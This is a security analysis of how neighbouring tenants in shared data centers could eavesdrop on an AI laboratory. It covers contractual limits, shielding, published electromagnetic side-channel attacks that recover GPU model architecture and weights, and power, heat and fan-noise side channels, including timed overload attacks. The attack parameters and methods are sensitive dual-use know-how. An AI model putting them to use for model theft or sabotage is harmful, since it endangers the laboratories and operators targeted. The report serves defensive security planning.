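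A contract may let a tenant review the landlord's security, for example by reading audit reports or touring the site, but this is not a right to open another customer's cabinet. The landlord may have a right to enter the neighbour's cage, but often only for purposes such as safety and maintenance. The laboratory could meet the Air Force's one-hour test only if the landlord would search the cage on request, at any hour, and the neighbour's contract permitted it.

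Landlords often promise to keep their customers' details private. This benefits an AI laboratory, which may want to hide which building holds its models, but the same promise to other tenants can prevent the landlord from telling the laboratory who its neighbours are.

Some contracts let the landlord move a customer to another part of the building. A laboratory that had measured the signals around its cage would then have to repeat the measurements in the new location. The Air Force requires staff to redo their reviews whenever the inspectable space shrinks or expands.

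The right to search and remove is the hardest clause to get because it needs the neighbour's consent. A bank, for instance, has its own secrets to protect and little reason to let an AI company open its racks. Renting the space next door and leaving it empty is a more realistic way to control it, but this is expensive and often impossible in the tightest markets.

Tenants outside the United States may have even less help. Shah and Feldman note that US regulators have no jurisdiction over foreign data centers. The Air Force counts areas on foreign-controlled bases as inspectable space only where the US government has authority to act with the host country's security staff. A laboratory that rents a cage abroad would have to rely on the landlord and the local authorities.

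### Unknown and changing tenants

If the landlord does agree to hand over a list of tenants, the laboratory can check it for companies with obvious links to a hostile state and decline the space if it finds one. This is worth doing, but the name on a contract doesn't show who controls the company, who pays for its equipment or who its customers are. If the neighbour is itself a hosting company, it may install servers that belong to someone else, and its contractors won't be on the list.

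The list also goes out of date. A neighbour can sublet part of its cage, sell its business or leave when its contract ends. Suppose ten other companies rent space in the building, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of leaving, subletting or getting a new owner. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one happens within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Over three years it is about 96 percent.

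The laboratory could ask the landlord to report such changes, and for the right to leave if it objects to a new tenant, but these terms would give it no authority over the neighbour's racks. The landlord can also report only the changes it knows about. It would notice a new company name on a contract, but might not notice when an existing tenant's shares change hands abroad.

Two US government efforts would have added some checks. According to Shah and Feldman, the Commerce Department proposed rules in 2024 that would have made US cloud providers verify who was using their servers to train AI models. A January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Both have effectively been abandoned. Even in force, they would have done little about emanations. The 2024 proposal concerned cloud customers,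 who may never enter the building. The 2025 rule required separate servers, but these can stand a metre apart.

### Shielding in place of distance

A reviewer may still accept a small inspectable space if shielding makes up the difference. This is reasonable, because distance helps only by weakening the signal. Germany's zoning rules use "equivalent" free-space attenuation, so a metal enclosure can count as extra metres if it weakens the signal as much as those metres would.

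In the example building, the laboratory would need about 24 dB of shielding for the neighbour across the aisle to receive no more than a listener 20 metres away in the open. It would need about 38 dB to match a listener at 100 metres and 58 dB to match one at 1,000 metres. These figures use the simple formula, which gives values that are too low for slow magnetic fields. For those fields, the 20-metre comparison requires about 73 dB. The laboratory can't assume that an ordinary mesh cage provides any of this shielding.

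Shielding against radio waves does not stop signals from escaping along cables and pipes. BSI requires an organisation to have sole control over the building's metal infrastructure throughout the controlled area, and says that an organisation sharing a building no longer has complete control. Such an organisation must use Level A devices, or put other suitable devices in a shielded enclosure with filters on every outgoing line.

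US rules allow similar solutions. NSTISS allows an entire facility to be shielded when its systems are so large and complex that protecting each machine would be impossible or far too expensive, which could well be true of a hall full of GPUs. It advises a thorough comparison of costs first. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which covers rooms for the most sensitive US intelligence, lets the official who approves a room accept non-standard protections if they are verifiable and at least equal to the standard. Its record of changes shows that the term "inspectable space" was removed from the TEMPEST checklist in 2012, but the Defense Department still defined and used the term in 2023.

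A shared building may therefore still be acceptable, but the laboratory has to measure how much signal gets out instead of relying on limits on who can get close. The standard US method for rating a building, as NSTISS describes it, compares signals in four bands between 10 and 1,000 MHz with reference measurements taken 20 metres apart in an open field. Voltage regulators switch at frequencies below 10 MHz, so a cage could score well and still let through the slow magnetic signals that vary with a GPU's workload. The laboratory would need to measure those signals separately.

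## What can be picked up from the next cage or the floor above?

The best public evidence on what a neighbour could learn from a laboratory's signals comes from experiments in which researchers tried to infer details of an AI model from the magnetic field or radio waves around the GPU running it. Their sensors were between a few millimetres and several metres away.

Some of the researchers looked for the model's architecture, which is the number of layers (the successive stages of the computation) and the type and size of each. They could reconstruct it fairly accurately for many models from several metres away. Others looked for the weights, but from one metre away they found only partial evidence about a few individual weights, and they needed 2 million recordings to get it.

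### A few millimetres from the hardware

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A GPU normally finishes one step of a neural network before it starts the next, and the current drops sharply in between. The drops show where each step begins and ends, and the current during a step has a pattern typical of that operation. The researchers trained one neural network to identify each step from its pattern and others to estimate the step's size.

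On an Nvidia Titan V card, the system labelled 96.8 percent of the signal correctly. It recovered the exact sequence of steps in 40 of 64 test networks, each from a single run. The attacker had to know the size of the input but not its content, and got the best results by training the system on the same model of GPU. The signal depended on the type of operation, not the numbers involved, so this sensor could reveal a network's structure but not its weights.

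In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues held a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and drones. They needed only one recording to identify which of 15 well-known image-recognition networks was running. But the attacker already knew the model was one of the 15, which made the task much easier than reconstructing an unknown network.

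Weights are harder to recover. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes extracting them from the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. It assumes an attacker who knows the model's structure and inputs, can open the device and place a probe at the best spot, and has an identical device to practise on. For one of the number formats tested, the attacker must also choose the inputs.

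Correlation analysis works by guessing. Suppose the attacker knows the input x to a multiplication and wants the weight w. Each bit that flips in the chip's storage uses a little power, so for each possible value of w, the attacker calculates w · x in binary and counts how many bits would flip when the result arrives.

For example, suppose the storage starts at zero each time and the inputs are 5, 4 and 7. A weight of 3 gives 15, 12 and 21, which flip 4, 2 and 3 bits. A weight of 4 gives 20, 16 and 28, which flip 2, 1 and 3 bits. If the signal is strongest for the first input and weakest for the second, 3 is the better guess. In a real GPU, thousands of other operations obscure the effect of one weight, so the attacker needs a great many recordings to tell which guess is right.

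Collecting the recordings took 10 days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. The target was a variation of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network whose smallest standard version has 5.3 million parameters. At five minutes each, 5.3 million weights would take about 50 years. Horvath and colleagues point out that the work can easily be split across machines, so a thousand of them could finish it in under three weeks. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

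*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) makes the close-range attack more efficient and applies it to the GPU's tensor cores, the matrix multiplication circuits that large models depend on. The attack, again on a Jetson Orin Nano, recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network.

The improvement came from the way a GPU divides its work. It runs threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, and a group often multiplies the same weight by many different inputs at once. *BarraCUDA* predicted the bit flips of one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* adds up the flips for all the results that depend on the same weight, which in this test was 16 at a time:

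predicted signal = flips in result 1 + flips in result 2 + … + flips in result 16

With this change, the attack needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings on average, compared with millions for *BarraCUDA*. The network uses each weight at several moments, and when the researchers combined three of them, they found one weight after just over 10,000 recordings. They still had to choose the inputs, setting most to zero so that each result depended on only one unknown weight.

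A neighbour can't carry out any of these close-range attacks from its own rack. They are more of a threat from a technician who gets inside the cage and hides a sensor there. A power cable would probably be an easier target than the server's chip, which sits under a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate. The experiments suggest that a sensor on the cable would reveal the model's structure more readily than its weights.

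### One metre away, through glass

*Kraken* also includes a test at a distance, which Horvath and colleagues believe is the first such test on a large language model. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights, on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip in open air, then 100 centimetres away behind glass.

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces. Each pass was visible directly in the recordings, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens in an answer. Batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, also affected the signal. Larger batches took longer, although not in proportion to their size.

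The researchers then tested whether the signal depended on the weights. They compared recordings in which one weight stayed the same with recordings in which it kept changing, and found a clear statistical difference with 300,000 recordings. This shows that information about the weight leaks, but not that anyone can work out its value.

To find out, they tried to recover individual weights from 100 centimetres away. Each result the GPU stores in this model is a sum of eight products:

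s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The researchers assumed they knew the inputs and the first seven weights, and looked only for w₈. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but all the weights in the model's first layer have magnitudes between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, which left 5,106 candidates. They fed in 4,000 inputs and recorded each one 500 times, for a total of 2 million recordings.

They did this for one weight in each of three matrices that the model uses to relate tokens to one another. The correct value ranked first among the candidates for the first matrix, fifth for the second and twelfth for the third. Chance would put it near the middle, with about 2,550 candidates above it, so the signal carried information about all three weights. But an eavesdropper who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the top dozen candidates is correct. The paper presents the three weights as examples and gives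 no success rate for weights in general.

The assumption about the other seven weights also makes the task much easier. An attacker who doesn't know them has to guess their combined contribution to the sum as well, which raises the number of possibilities for each weight to as many as 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion. The attacker also has to keep that contribution constant from one recording to the next. This is very difficult in a language model, because each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't adjust one by one. Horvath and colleagues suggest that it might take something like a laser aimed at the chip, which an attacker can't do from the next cage.

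Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a relatively small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An eavesdropper who identifies the public model needs to recover only the extra weights, although there can still be hundreds of thousands of them. This shortcut doesn't work against a laboratory that trains its own model and keeps all the weights secret.

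The test also does not show how far the signal would carry beyond one metre. The paper calculates that the far field starts about 1 centimetre from the chip, but warns that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the whole card is the source and is about 30 centimetres long, the same formula gives about 1.5 metres. Both antenna positions would then be in the near field, where signals can weaken faster with distance. In the experiment, 1 million recordings at 25 centimetres gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres behind glass.

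The authors themselves conclude that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would solve the problem at a distance.

### Several metres away, through walls

An attacker can read a model's structure from further away. *Kraken* cites Clairvoyance, a 2022 attack that picked up the structure of image networks at a distance and through obstacles. Another 2022 attack, Graphics Peeping Unit, inferred keystrokes from a distance by tracking how a GPU's voltage and clock speed change with its load.

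In 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues described an attack called ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. They say it can reconstruct new structures, whereas earlier long-range attacks such as Clairvoyance could only recognise structures they had seen before. The paper won an award at NDSS, a leading security conference, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*. The researchers tested five consumer graphics cards, but some press coverage overstated this, including Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*.

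ModelSpy relies mainly on memory traffic. Different layers read and write memory in different patterns, and these patterns modulate the radio signals that the GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators give off. The researchers first trained a neural network on memory-traffic logs, which they could collect automatically in large numbers from their own GPUs, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings.

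The researchers tested their method on 260 networks it had not seen before. At the usual distance of one metre, it labelled 97.6 percent of the signal with the correct layer type and correctly identified 94.0 percent of the layers' settings, such as their sizes. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. When the researchers applied Maia and colleagues' method to the same signals, it labelled 87.1 percent correctly.

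They then varied the conditions for one of the cards, an RTX 3060 Ti.

| Condition | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, usual distance | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi transmitter 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi transmitter 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
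| Receiver 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Receiver 7 m away | 42.3% | Not stated in the text |

Xiao and colleagues consider the attack effective up to 6 metres. In a preliminary test with a larger dish antenna, it worked from more than 10 metres away.

If the laboratory's cage held a desktop computer with one of these cards, a neighbour 1.2 metres away across the aisle would be well within range. The tenant 5 metres overhead would also be within range if there were no floor between them. The concrete wall in the table made little difference, probably because the receiver was close enough to have signal to spare. At 5 metres there is much less to spare, since accuracy collapses between 6 and 7 metres. A floor that weakens the signal by 9 dB, the lower of the two estimates, would leave the tenant upstairs with the same signal as a receiver 14 metres away in the open. The small antenna would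 probably fail at that distance, but a dish might still work.

### Why structure is easier to find than weights

A model's structure produces a larger and slower signal than its weights do. When a GPU moves from one layer to the next, most of the chip changes activity, often for milliseconds at a time. ModelSpy can therefore reduce its recordings to one reading every tenth of a millisecond and still follow the layers. A GPU with a 2 GHz clock runs 200,000 cycles between readings. A weight affects only a few bits for a cycle or so each time the GPU uses it, while thousands of other calculations run at the same time.

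The strongest radio signals are also not the best ones for recovering weights. Horvath and colleagues found that the RTX 4090 emitted much more strongly at its memory frequency than at the frequency of its processing cores. Memory traffic can be used to learn a lot about which layer is running, but the researchers expected the weaker signal from the cores to contain more information about the numbers in each calculation, so they had to use that signal.

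Recovering a network's structure also requires very little prior knowledge. An eavesdropper can train on other networks, then record the target once without knowing its inputs. Recovering the weights by correlation analysis requires known inputs, because without them the attacker can't predict which bits will flip. It also requires the structure, which shows which calculation uses which weight and when. An attacker therefore has to recover the structure before the weights, and may recover only the structure.

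A model's structure contains far less information to recover than its weights. A language model usually repeats the same block of layers many times, so a few dozen numbers can describe most of its structure. Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion weights of 16 bits each, and frontier models are much larger. At *BarraCUDA*'s five minutes per weight, a billion weights would take about 9,500 years of computing. Recording time doesn't grow in the same way, because one set of recordings can serve for many weights. *Kraken* names computing as the main obstacle to extracting a complete model.

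An attacker can also correct mistakes in a reconstructed structure, because the output of one layer has to fit the input of the next. Maia and colleagues used rules like this to adjust their estimates. Wrong weights can't be detected this way, and if the attacker uses each recovered weight to find the next, an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

Security researchers consider structure leaks realistic. Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* quotes Mehmet Sencan of the nonprofit Atlas Computing on an attack in which another team extracted a model's structure from a Google AI chip. He said that anyone who runs a model on a server without physical security has to assume that extensive probing could reveal the model's architecture.

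### From a desktop computer to a data hall

The Maia, Horvath and Xiao teams tested graphics cards or small embedded computers, not the GPU servers that AI laboratories rent, and none of them ran their experiments in a working shared hall. It is therefore uncertain how far their results apply to one, and several differences make eavesdropping there harder.

A metal chassis encloses the GPUs in most servers, and the rack adds more metal. If the chassis weakened the signal by 20 dB, ModelSpy's range of 6 metres would shrink to about 60 centimetres, or half the width of the aisle. But signals can escape through seams and the openings needed for air and cables. The loss could be more or less than 20 dB, and could change if a technician refits a panel badly.

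The memory is also different. On the cards that ModelSpy attacked, data travels across the circuit board to separate memory chips. The much shorter connections to an AI accelerator's in-package memory probably radiate less. But these accelerators draw more power than a consumer card, so their voltage regulators handle larger currents. Without measurements of server GPUs, it's hard to say which effect matters more.

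ModelSpy also works less well on unfamiliar systems. When the researchers trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, it labelled only 70.5 percent of the signal correctly on average. A neighbour could avoid this problem by buying the same GPUs as the laboratory, but copying the laboratory's software would be harder. When the researchers trained ModelSpy on one common software library and tested it on another, accuracy fell as low as 66.9 percent. A large AI laboratory often writes or modifies its own software, and may use types of layer that it has never published. Xiao and colleagues say that ModelSpy has difficulty with designs missing from its training data, and Maia and colleagues suggest non-standard software as a defence.

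Mixed batches are a particular problem for a neighbour trying to recover the weights. In some of *Kraken*'s leakage tests, the GPU processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, so their effects added up. But a commercial service combines requests from many users, and the neighbour knows the content of few if any of them. It could sign up as a customer and send its own prompts, but the service might process them in another building and would usually mix them with other people's. Even batches of known inputs slow the attack down. On the Orin Nano, *BarraCUDA* needed about two days to collect and align recordings with one input at a time, and five days with batches of 16.

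Mixing also hides the length of any one answer. *Kraken* could count tokens because all the requests in the batch started and finished together. Many services add new requests to a batch as old ones finish, so a neighbour might see how fast the model produces tokens but not how many go to each user.

A data hall has far more background noise than the rooms in these experiments. The Wi-Fi transmitter noticeably harmed the attack at one metre but had almost no effect at two, which suggests that machines close to the target or the antenna will interfere the most. Some of those machines may belong to the eavesdropper, who can turn them off.

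### Thousands of GPUs at once

Most of the nearby machines will be the laboratory's own GPUs. Whether their signals mask each other depends on how the laboratory divides the work among them.

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so one common method splits each layer across several. These GPUs start and finish every layer together, so the pattern that reveals the model's structure appears in all their signals at the same time. Some current racks hold 72 GPUs. If all of them work in step, their combined signal has about 72 times the power of one GPU's signal, a gain of 19 dB, which would nearly offset a chassis that blocks 20 dB.

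The same arrangement makes individual weights harder to find, because each GPU holds a different part of the layer. An eavesdropper looking for a weight on one GPU picks up the signals from the other 71 as noise. The number of recordings needed for correlation analysis rises roughly in proportion to the noise power. If all 72 GPUs emitted equally strong signals from the same distance, *Kraken*'s 2 million recordings could become 144 million. Collecting them at ten a second would take five and a half months, and the attacker would still need to know the inputs.

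Laboratories can also give each GPU a different group of layers, so that several layers run at once and the GPUs' signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues expect this to be a challenge for ModelSpy. They suggest that several antennas might separate the signals, but leave testing this to future work. If a laboratory runs many independent copies of a model for different users, the copies won't be synchronized, so their signals will mask each other better.

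A sensor placed at the hardware can avoid much of this confusion. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a computer with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. From the next cage, two GPUs in the same server are in almost the same direction and at almost the same distance, so they are much harder to separate.

Running extra work on the target GPU hides the model more reliably. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated calculations alongside the network and gradually increased the load. Their system still worked under light background use, but its accuracy dropped below 50 percent once the extra work used 45 to 50 percent of the GPU's capacity. Xiao and colleagues propose running dummy models to hide the real one, but warn that this slows the real one down and could cost an AI company a lot of money.

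Training runs are less studied. Maia and colleagues looked only at finished models, and ModelSpy and the weight attacks also targeted inference. The accelerators' shared rhythm should make a training run easy to detect. But the weights change after every cycle, so an eavesdropper can't average recordings of one weight over a long period as they could with a finished model.

### Months in one place

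A neighbour's great advantage over the researchers is time. Xiao and colleagues imagined an attacker who walks past an office with the receiver in a backpack, but a receiver in a rented rack can record the same model for months. Averaging a hundred well-aligned repetitions would gain 20 dB, which would offset the loss from the chassis in the earlier example.

The neighbour can also practise on site by installing the same type of GPU server in its own rack, running models whose structure it knows, and learning how their signals look in that hall. It can wait for quieter periods, such as the first days after an installation, when engineers may test one server at a time. University researchers rarely have to deal with a noisy hall, but unlike them, the neighbour can spend months studying the noise.

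Extra time helps an eavesdropper most with things that stay the same. A finished model keeps its structure and weights for as long as the laboratory runs that version, so the eavesdropper can keep gathering evidence about them. A user's prompt usually passes through the GPUs only once, so there is one chance to record it. The laboratory can shorten the useful period without meaning to. A new model version makes earlier recordings of the weights largely useless, and a software update or a change in how the GPUs share work can force the eavesdropper to learn the signals again.

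## What do shared power and cooling reveal?

Small voltage changes on a shared distribution unit or uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can show a neighbouring tenant how much power a laboratory uses and when. In an air-cooled hall, heat and fan noise can show the same thing. None of these measurements requires an antenna, and they may be enough to reveal when a training run starts and ends. These signals carry much less detail than radio emission from a GPU, and the researchers who measured them weren't trying to recover a model.

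### How one tenant changes another's voltage

Electricity loses some voltage in every cable it flows through. Ohm's law gives the loss as the current multiplied by the cable's resistance. If two tenants share the cable between a UPS and a distribution unit, both their currents flow through it, so the voltage at the distribution unit is

voltage = UPS voltage − resistance × (laboratory's current + neighbour's current)

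For alternating current, engineers use impedance, which adds the effects of magnetic and electric fields to resistance, but resistance alone gives a reasonable estimate.

Suppose the UPS holds each of the supply's three phases at 240 volts, and the shared cable has a resistance of 0.001 ohms per phase. The laboratory's four racks draw 360 kW, or 500 amps per phase, and the neighbour draws 100 amps per phase. The distribution unit receives 240 − 0.001 × 600 = 239.4 volts. When the laboratory's training run pauses to exchange results, its current drops to 200 amps per phase and the voltage rises to 239.7 volts.

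The neighbour's own load hasn't changed, so it can tell that someone else's has, and it can work out by how much. If it switches on another 50 amps of its own equipment and sees the voltage fall by 0.05 volts, it can calculate that the cable's resistance is 0.001 ohms. The rise of 0.3 volts then means the other tenants are drawing 300 amps less on each phase, or about 216 kW less in total.

In practice, the UPS is rarely steady enough for this. In *Ohm’s Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) recorded a UPS whose output varied by as much as 5 volts over 12 hours, while the load on their small group of servers changed the voltage drop in the cable by only a few millivolts. Even a very good UPS may hold its output only to within 3 percent, about 7 volts in the example above. A neighbour who watched for low voltage would therefore mostly detect changes in the UPS output.

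Regular changes in power use are easier to detect. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers, with permission, made several CPU servers in one of the world's top 20 supercomputers switch between high and low power once a second. The voltage in their own laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, began to swing by 0.2 volts at the same rate. They controlled only a small share of the machine, and its batteries and flywheels probably absorbed part of the change.

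A neighbour in the same building could plausibly detect the rhythm of a large training run from the voltage alone. The rhythm is less exact than a test signal, but the run may use most of the machines in a hall, and the neighbour shares more of the wiring than a laboratory a kilometre away does.

### The ripple from power supplies

Islam and Ren found a better signal in the servers' power supplies. Each supply contains a power factor correction circuit, which makes the current drawn by the supply follow the smooth rise and fall of the mains voltage. The circuit does this by switching 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, which leaves a small ripple in the current. By Ohm's law, the current ripple produces a voltage ripple on the shared cable.

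The ripple grows stronger as the server uses more power. Its frequency is far above the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, so an eavesdropper can filter out the mains and most of the UPS's variation.

To test this, Islam and Ren connected 13 Dell servers to one distribution unit in a university server room and divided them among three ordinary tenants and an attacker. For 12 hours the servers followed patterns of power use from Facebook, Baidu and two public computing logs. An oscilloscope plugged into the distribution unit measured the voltage 200,000 times a second. A real attacker could hide a coin-sized sensor inside a server's power supply, where a landlord is unlikely to look, and many modern power supplies already contain a suitable sensor.

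The three tenants' power supplies switched at about 63, 66 and 70 kHz, so the researchers could follow each tenant separately. The correlations between each tenant's ripple and its actual power were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two tenants with the same model of power supply would be harder to tell apart. An AI laboratory surrounded by ordinary businesses might be easier to identify, because its equipment differs from theirs.

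The test was small. The three ordinary tenants had 1.3 kW in total, about as much as one modern GPU and its share of a server. Islam and Ren also simulated a larger building with a three-phase supply, using 50 slightly varied copies of their recordings. The method still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy, but the attacker needed a rack on each of the three pairs of phases.

AI racks also use much larger power supplies than the 350 W and 495 W units in the experiment. Supplies of about 1 kW or more may contain two correction circuits that switch in turn, which makes the ripple smaller and spreads it over more frequencies. Islam and Ren expected the ripple to remain useful in such supplies, but their servers didn't use this design.

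### Heat and fan noise

The same group at the University of California, Riverside also studied signals that travel through the air. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) simulated a 200 kW hall in which some of the hot air from each tenant's servers drifted to other racks. The attacker had six racks, each with a temperature sensor, and the other tenants had 42.

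Temperature alone was a poor guide to total load, because a nearby rack warmed the sensors much more than a distant one. The attacker therefore needed a model of how air moved through the hall, which it could build after seeing the layout on a visit. It combined this model with a Kalman filter, which predicts a hidden quantity and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

The filter estimated the other tenants' total load with an average error of about 3 percent. For a load of 180 kW, that would be an error of about 5 kW, the capacity of one simulated rack. But much of the load was constant, which made it easier to estimate, and the filter took up to 15 minutes to catch up with a large, sudden change.

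Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *Why Some Like It Loud* that the sound energy from their Dell servers' fans rose with roughly the 6.8th power of the servers' electricity use, so a 10 percent increase in electricity use nearly doubled the sound energy.

The researchers tested the method in a working data center on their campus. The air conditioning was much louder than the servers, but most of its noise was below 200 Hz, so they could filter it out. They used one real rack of 20 servers and two loudspeakers that played recordings of other servers. Four microphones recorded the combined sound, and software separated it into a few groups of sources so that the nearest rack wouldn't drown out the rest.

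Karimi and Arab (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, reused sound recordings from this work. They trained a small neural network to sort each 20 seconds of sound into one of four levels of power use. It was right 97 percent of the time in recordings from a quiet laboratory and 85 percent with air-conditioning noise. However, they chose training and test samples at random from the same recordings, so many test samples probably came from within a minute of a training sample. Accuracy could well be lower in a different hall.

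Heat and sound are less useful against a modern AI rack. Their range is about 5 to 10 metres, and both depend on air cooling. A liquid-cooled rack releases less hot air, and its fans do less work. Barriers between hot and cold aisles also reduce the heat that drifts out. When the simulation included barriers assumed to cut this heat by 90 percent, the attacker was less accurate but still did better than chance.

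### Timing an overload

The Riverside researchers studied whether a malicious tenant could cause a power cut. Landlords often sell more power than their equipment can deliver, typically 120 kW for every 100 kW of capacity, because tenants rarely all need their full share at once. Contracts usually limit each tenant to about 80 percent of its share, except for occasional peaks. An attacker could wait until the other tenants were using a lot of power and then use its full share. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it overloaded the equipment for at least five minutes, which can be long enough to trip a circuit breaker.

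| Signal | Test | Delay | Opportunities the attacker caught | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Simulated 200 kW hall | Up to 100 seconds | 54% | 53% |
| Fan noise | Campus data center, one real rack and two loudspeakers | About a minute after a large change | 54% | 48% |
| Voltage ripple | 13 servers on one distribution unit | About a second | 64% | 50% |

The researchers calculated these rates by extending the sound and voltage recordings into simulated years. In both cases, opportunities existed about 7 percent of the time, so attacks at random times would have succeeded only about 7 percent of the time.

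These success rates matter to a saboteur, but someone who wants to know what a laboratory is doing would care more about how closely the estimated load follows the real one. The ripple is the most promising of the three signals for that purpose, because it tracked individual tenants, responded within a second and travelled through the wiring, where distance matters less.

### What a load trace could disclose

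A load trace records how much power a tenant uses over time. A large training run would probably appear as a sudden rise, followed by weeks of fairly steady high power and a sudden fall. Inference load tends to follow user demand, so it is more likely to rise during the day and fall at night. A laboratory that runs other work when demand is low would make the two harder to tell apart.

An observer could also estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a laboratory's private hall draws 14 MW for 60 days. If a rack of 72 GPUs uses 100 kW, each GPU accounts for about 1.4 kW, so the hall contains roughly 10,000 GPUs, which would provide about 14.4 million GPU-hours in that time. The observer would still have to guess the type of GPU and how efficiently the laboratory used it, but even a rough estimate could help a competitor judge how large the next model will be.

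Power readings would also reveal failures. One broken GPU lowers a 14 MW load by only 1.4 kW, which is too little to notice, but it can stop the entire run. The load may then fall by several megawatts until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy. Someone who counted these interruptions over a few months could learn how reliable the laboratory's system was. A long period of low power would suggest that the laboratory had idle capacity, or was waiting for equipment or for researchers to prepare the next run.

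All of this is easier if the trace covers only the laboratory. A neighbour who measures the total load on a shared UPS has to separate the laboratory's load from everyone else's. The measurement may also cover only part of a run that extends across several halls or buildings.

A slow load trace can't reveal a model's weights. A meter that takes one reading a second, accurate to one part in a thousand, provides at most about 10 bits per second. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. Collecting that many would take more than 50,000 years, even if every reading depended only on the weights.

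This limit doesn't protect against a faster sensor. A sensor taking 200,000 12-bit readings a second would collect 16 trillion bits in about 77 days. The weights are still very hard to recover this way because most of the detail disappears before it reaches the shared cable.

### Where the detail is lost

Fluctuations in a GPU's power draw first weaken inside the server. Capacitors near the GPU store small amounts of energy and supply it during brief peaks. The server's power supply has larger capacitors, and its correction circuit usually takes tens of milliseconds or longer to adjust to changes in load. If the circuit behaves like a simple filter that starts to block fluctuations above 10 Hz, a 1,000 Hz fluctuation shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, a loss of 40 dB.

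Many neural network layers run in milliseconds or less. Maia and colleagues could detect them because their sensor was on the GPU's own power cable, before the server's power supply had smoothed the signal. A neighbour measures the voltage on the other side of that power supply, after this smoothing. The ripple has the same problem because its strength depends on the same slow adjustments. Some radio-frequency signals can still pass through the power supply and along the cable, but these are separate from the load changes that these studies measured.

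The UPS removes more detail if it converts all the incoming power to direct current and back. Its capacitors and filters block most of the ripple, so a tenant on a different UPS would have trouble measuring it. Slow changes still get through, because a UPS has to draw more power when its load stays high. Its batteries normally supply power only during a power cut and don't smooth the everyday load unless the landlord has set them up to.

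Averaging over many GPUs hides what each one is doing. Suppose the power of each of the 10,000 GPUs varies by about 500 watts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total varies by about

500 W × √10,000 = 50 kW

which is less than 0.4 percent of the hall's 14 MW. If they all speed up and pause together, as they tend to in a training run, the total varies by

500 W × 10,000 = 5 MW

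or about 36 percent.

### The landlord's meters

A landlord already has a meter on each tenant's supply, so it can measure the laboratory's load directly, without other tenants' loads mixed in and without inferring it from ripples or fan noise. Islam and colleagues note that landlords use these meters for billing and to check that tenants stay within their limits.

The amount of detail depends on the metering system. A bill may need only the month's total energy, and sometimes the highest average power over 15 or 30 minutes. But a landlord also has to prevent overloads, so its system might store a reading every minute or few seconds. If each rack's connection to the busway has its own meter, the records could also show which racks work together and which are idle.

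Cooling provides a second measurement, because a landlord can calculate how much heat the water carries away:

heat in kW = 4.2 × water flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

Cooling water that flows at 10 litres per second and warms by 8.6°C carries away about 360 kW of heat, which matches the power used by the four racks in the earlier example. Water temperature changes too slowly to show the rhythm of a training run, but it can show when the run starts and ends. A laboratory that restricts access to the electricity readings therefore needs to restrict the cooling readings too.

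The landlord's employees may share access to the records with contractors who maintain the meters and a software company that stores the readings. If the laboratory rents its GPUs from a cloud provider, the electricity bill goes to the provider, and the laboratory may have no say in who sees it. A spy might find it easier to bribe someone with access to the records, or break into the monitoring system, than to hide a sensor in a neighbouring rack.

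Landlords can also reveal a tenant's activity by accident. Islam and Ren describe a proposed market for managing power shortages that would have shown every tenant when the building's total load was high, so an attacker would not have had to work out the timing.

### Separate supplies and filters

A laboratory can ask for its own distribution units, UPS and transformer, so that its neighbours no longer share the cables closest to its racks. Its supply still meets theirs somewhere, perhaps in the landlord's main switchgear or at the utility's substation. The supercomputer test showed that a large, regular change in load can remain measurable beyond that point.

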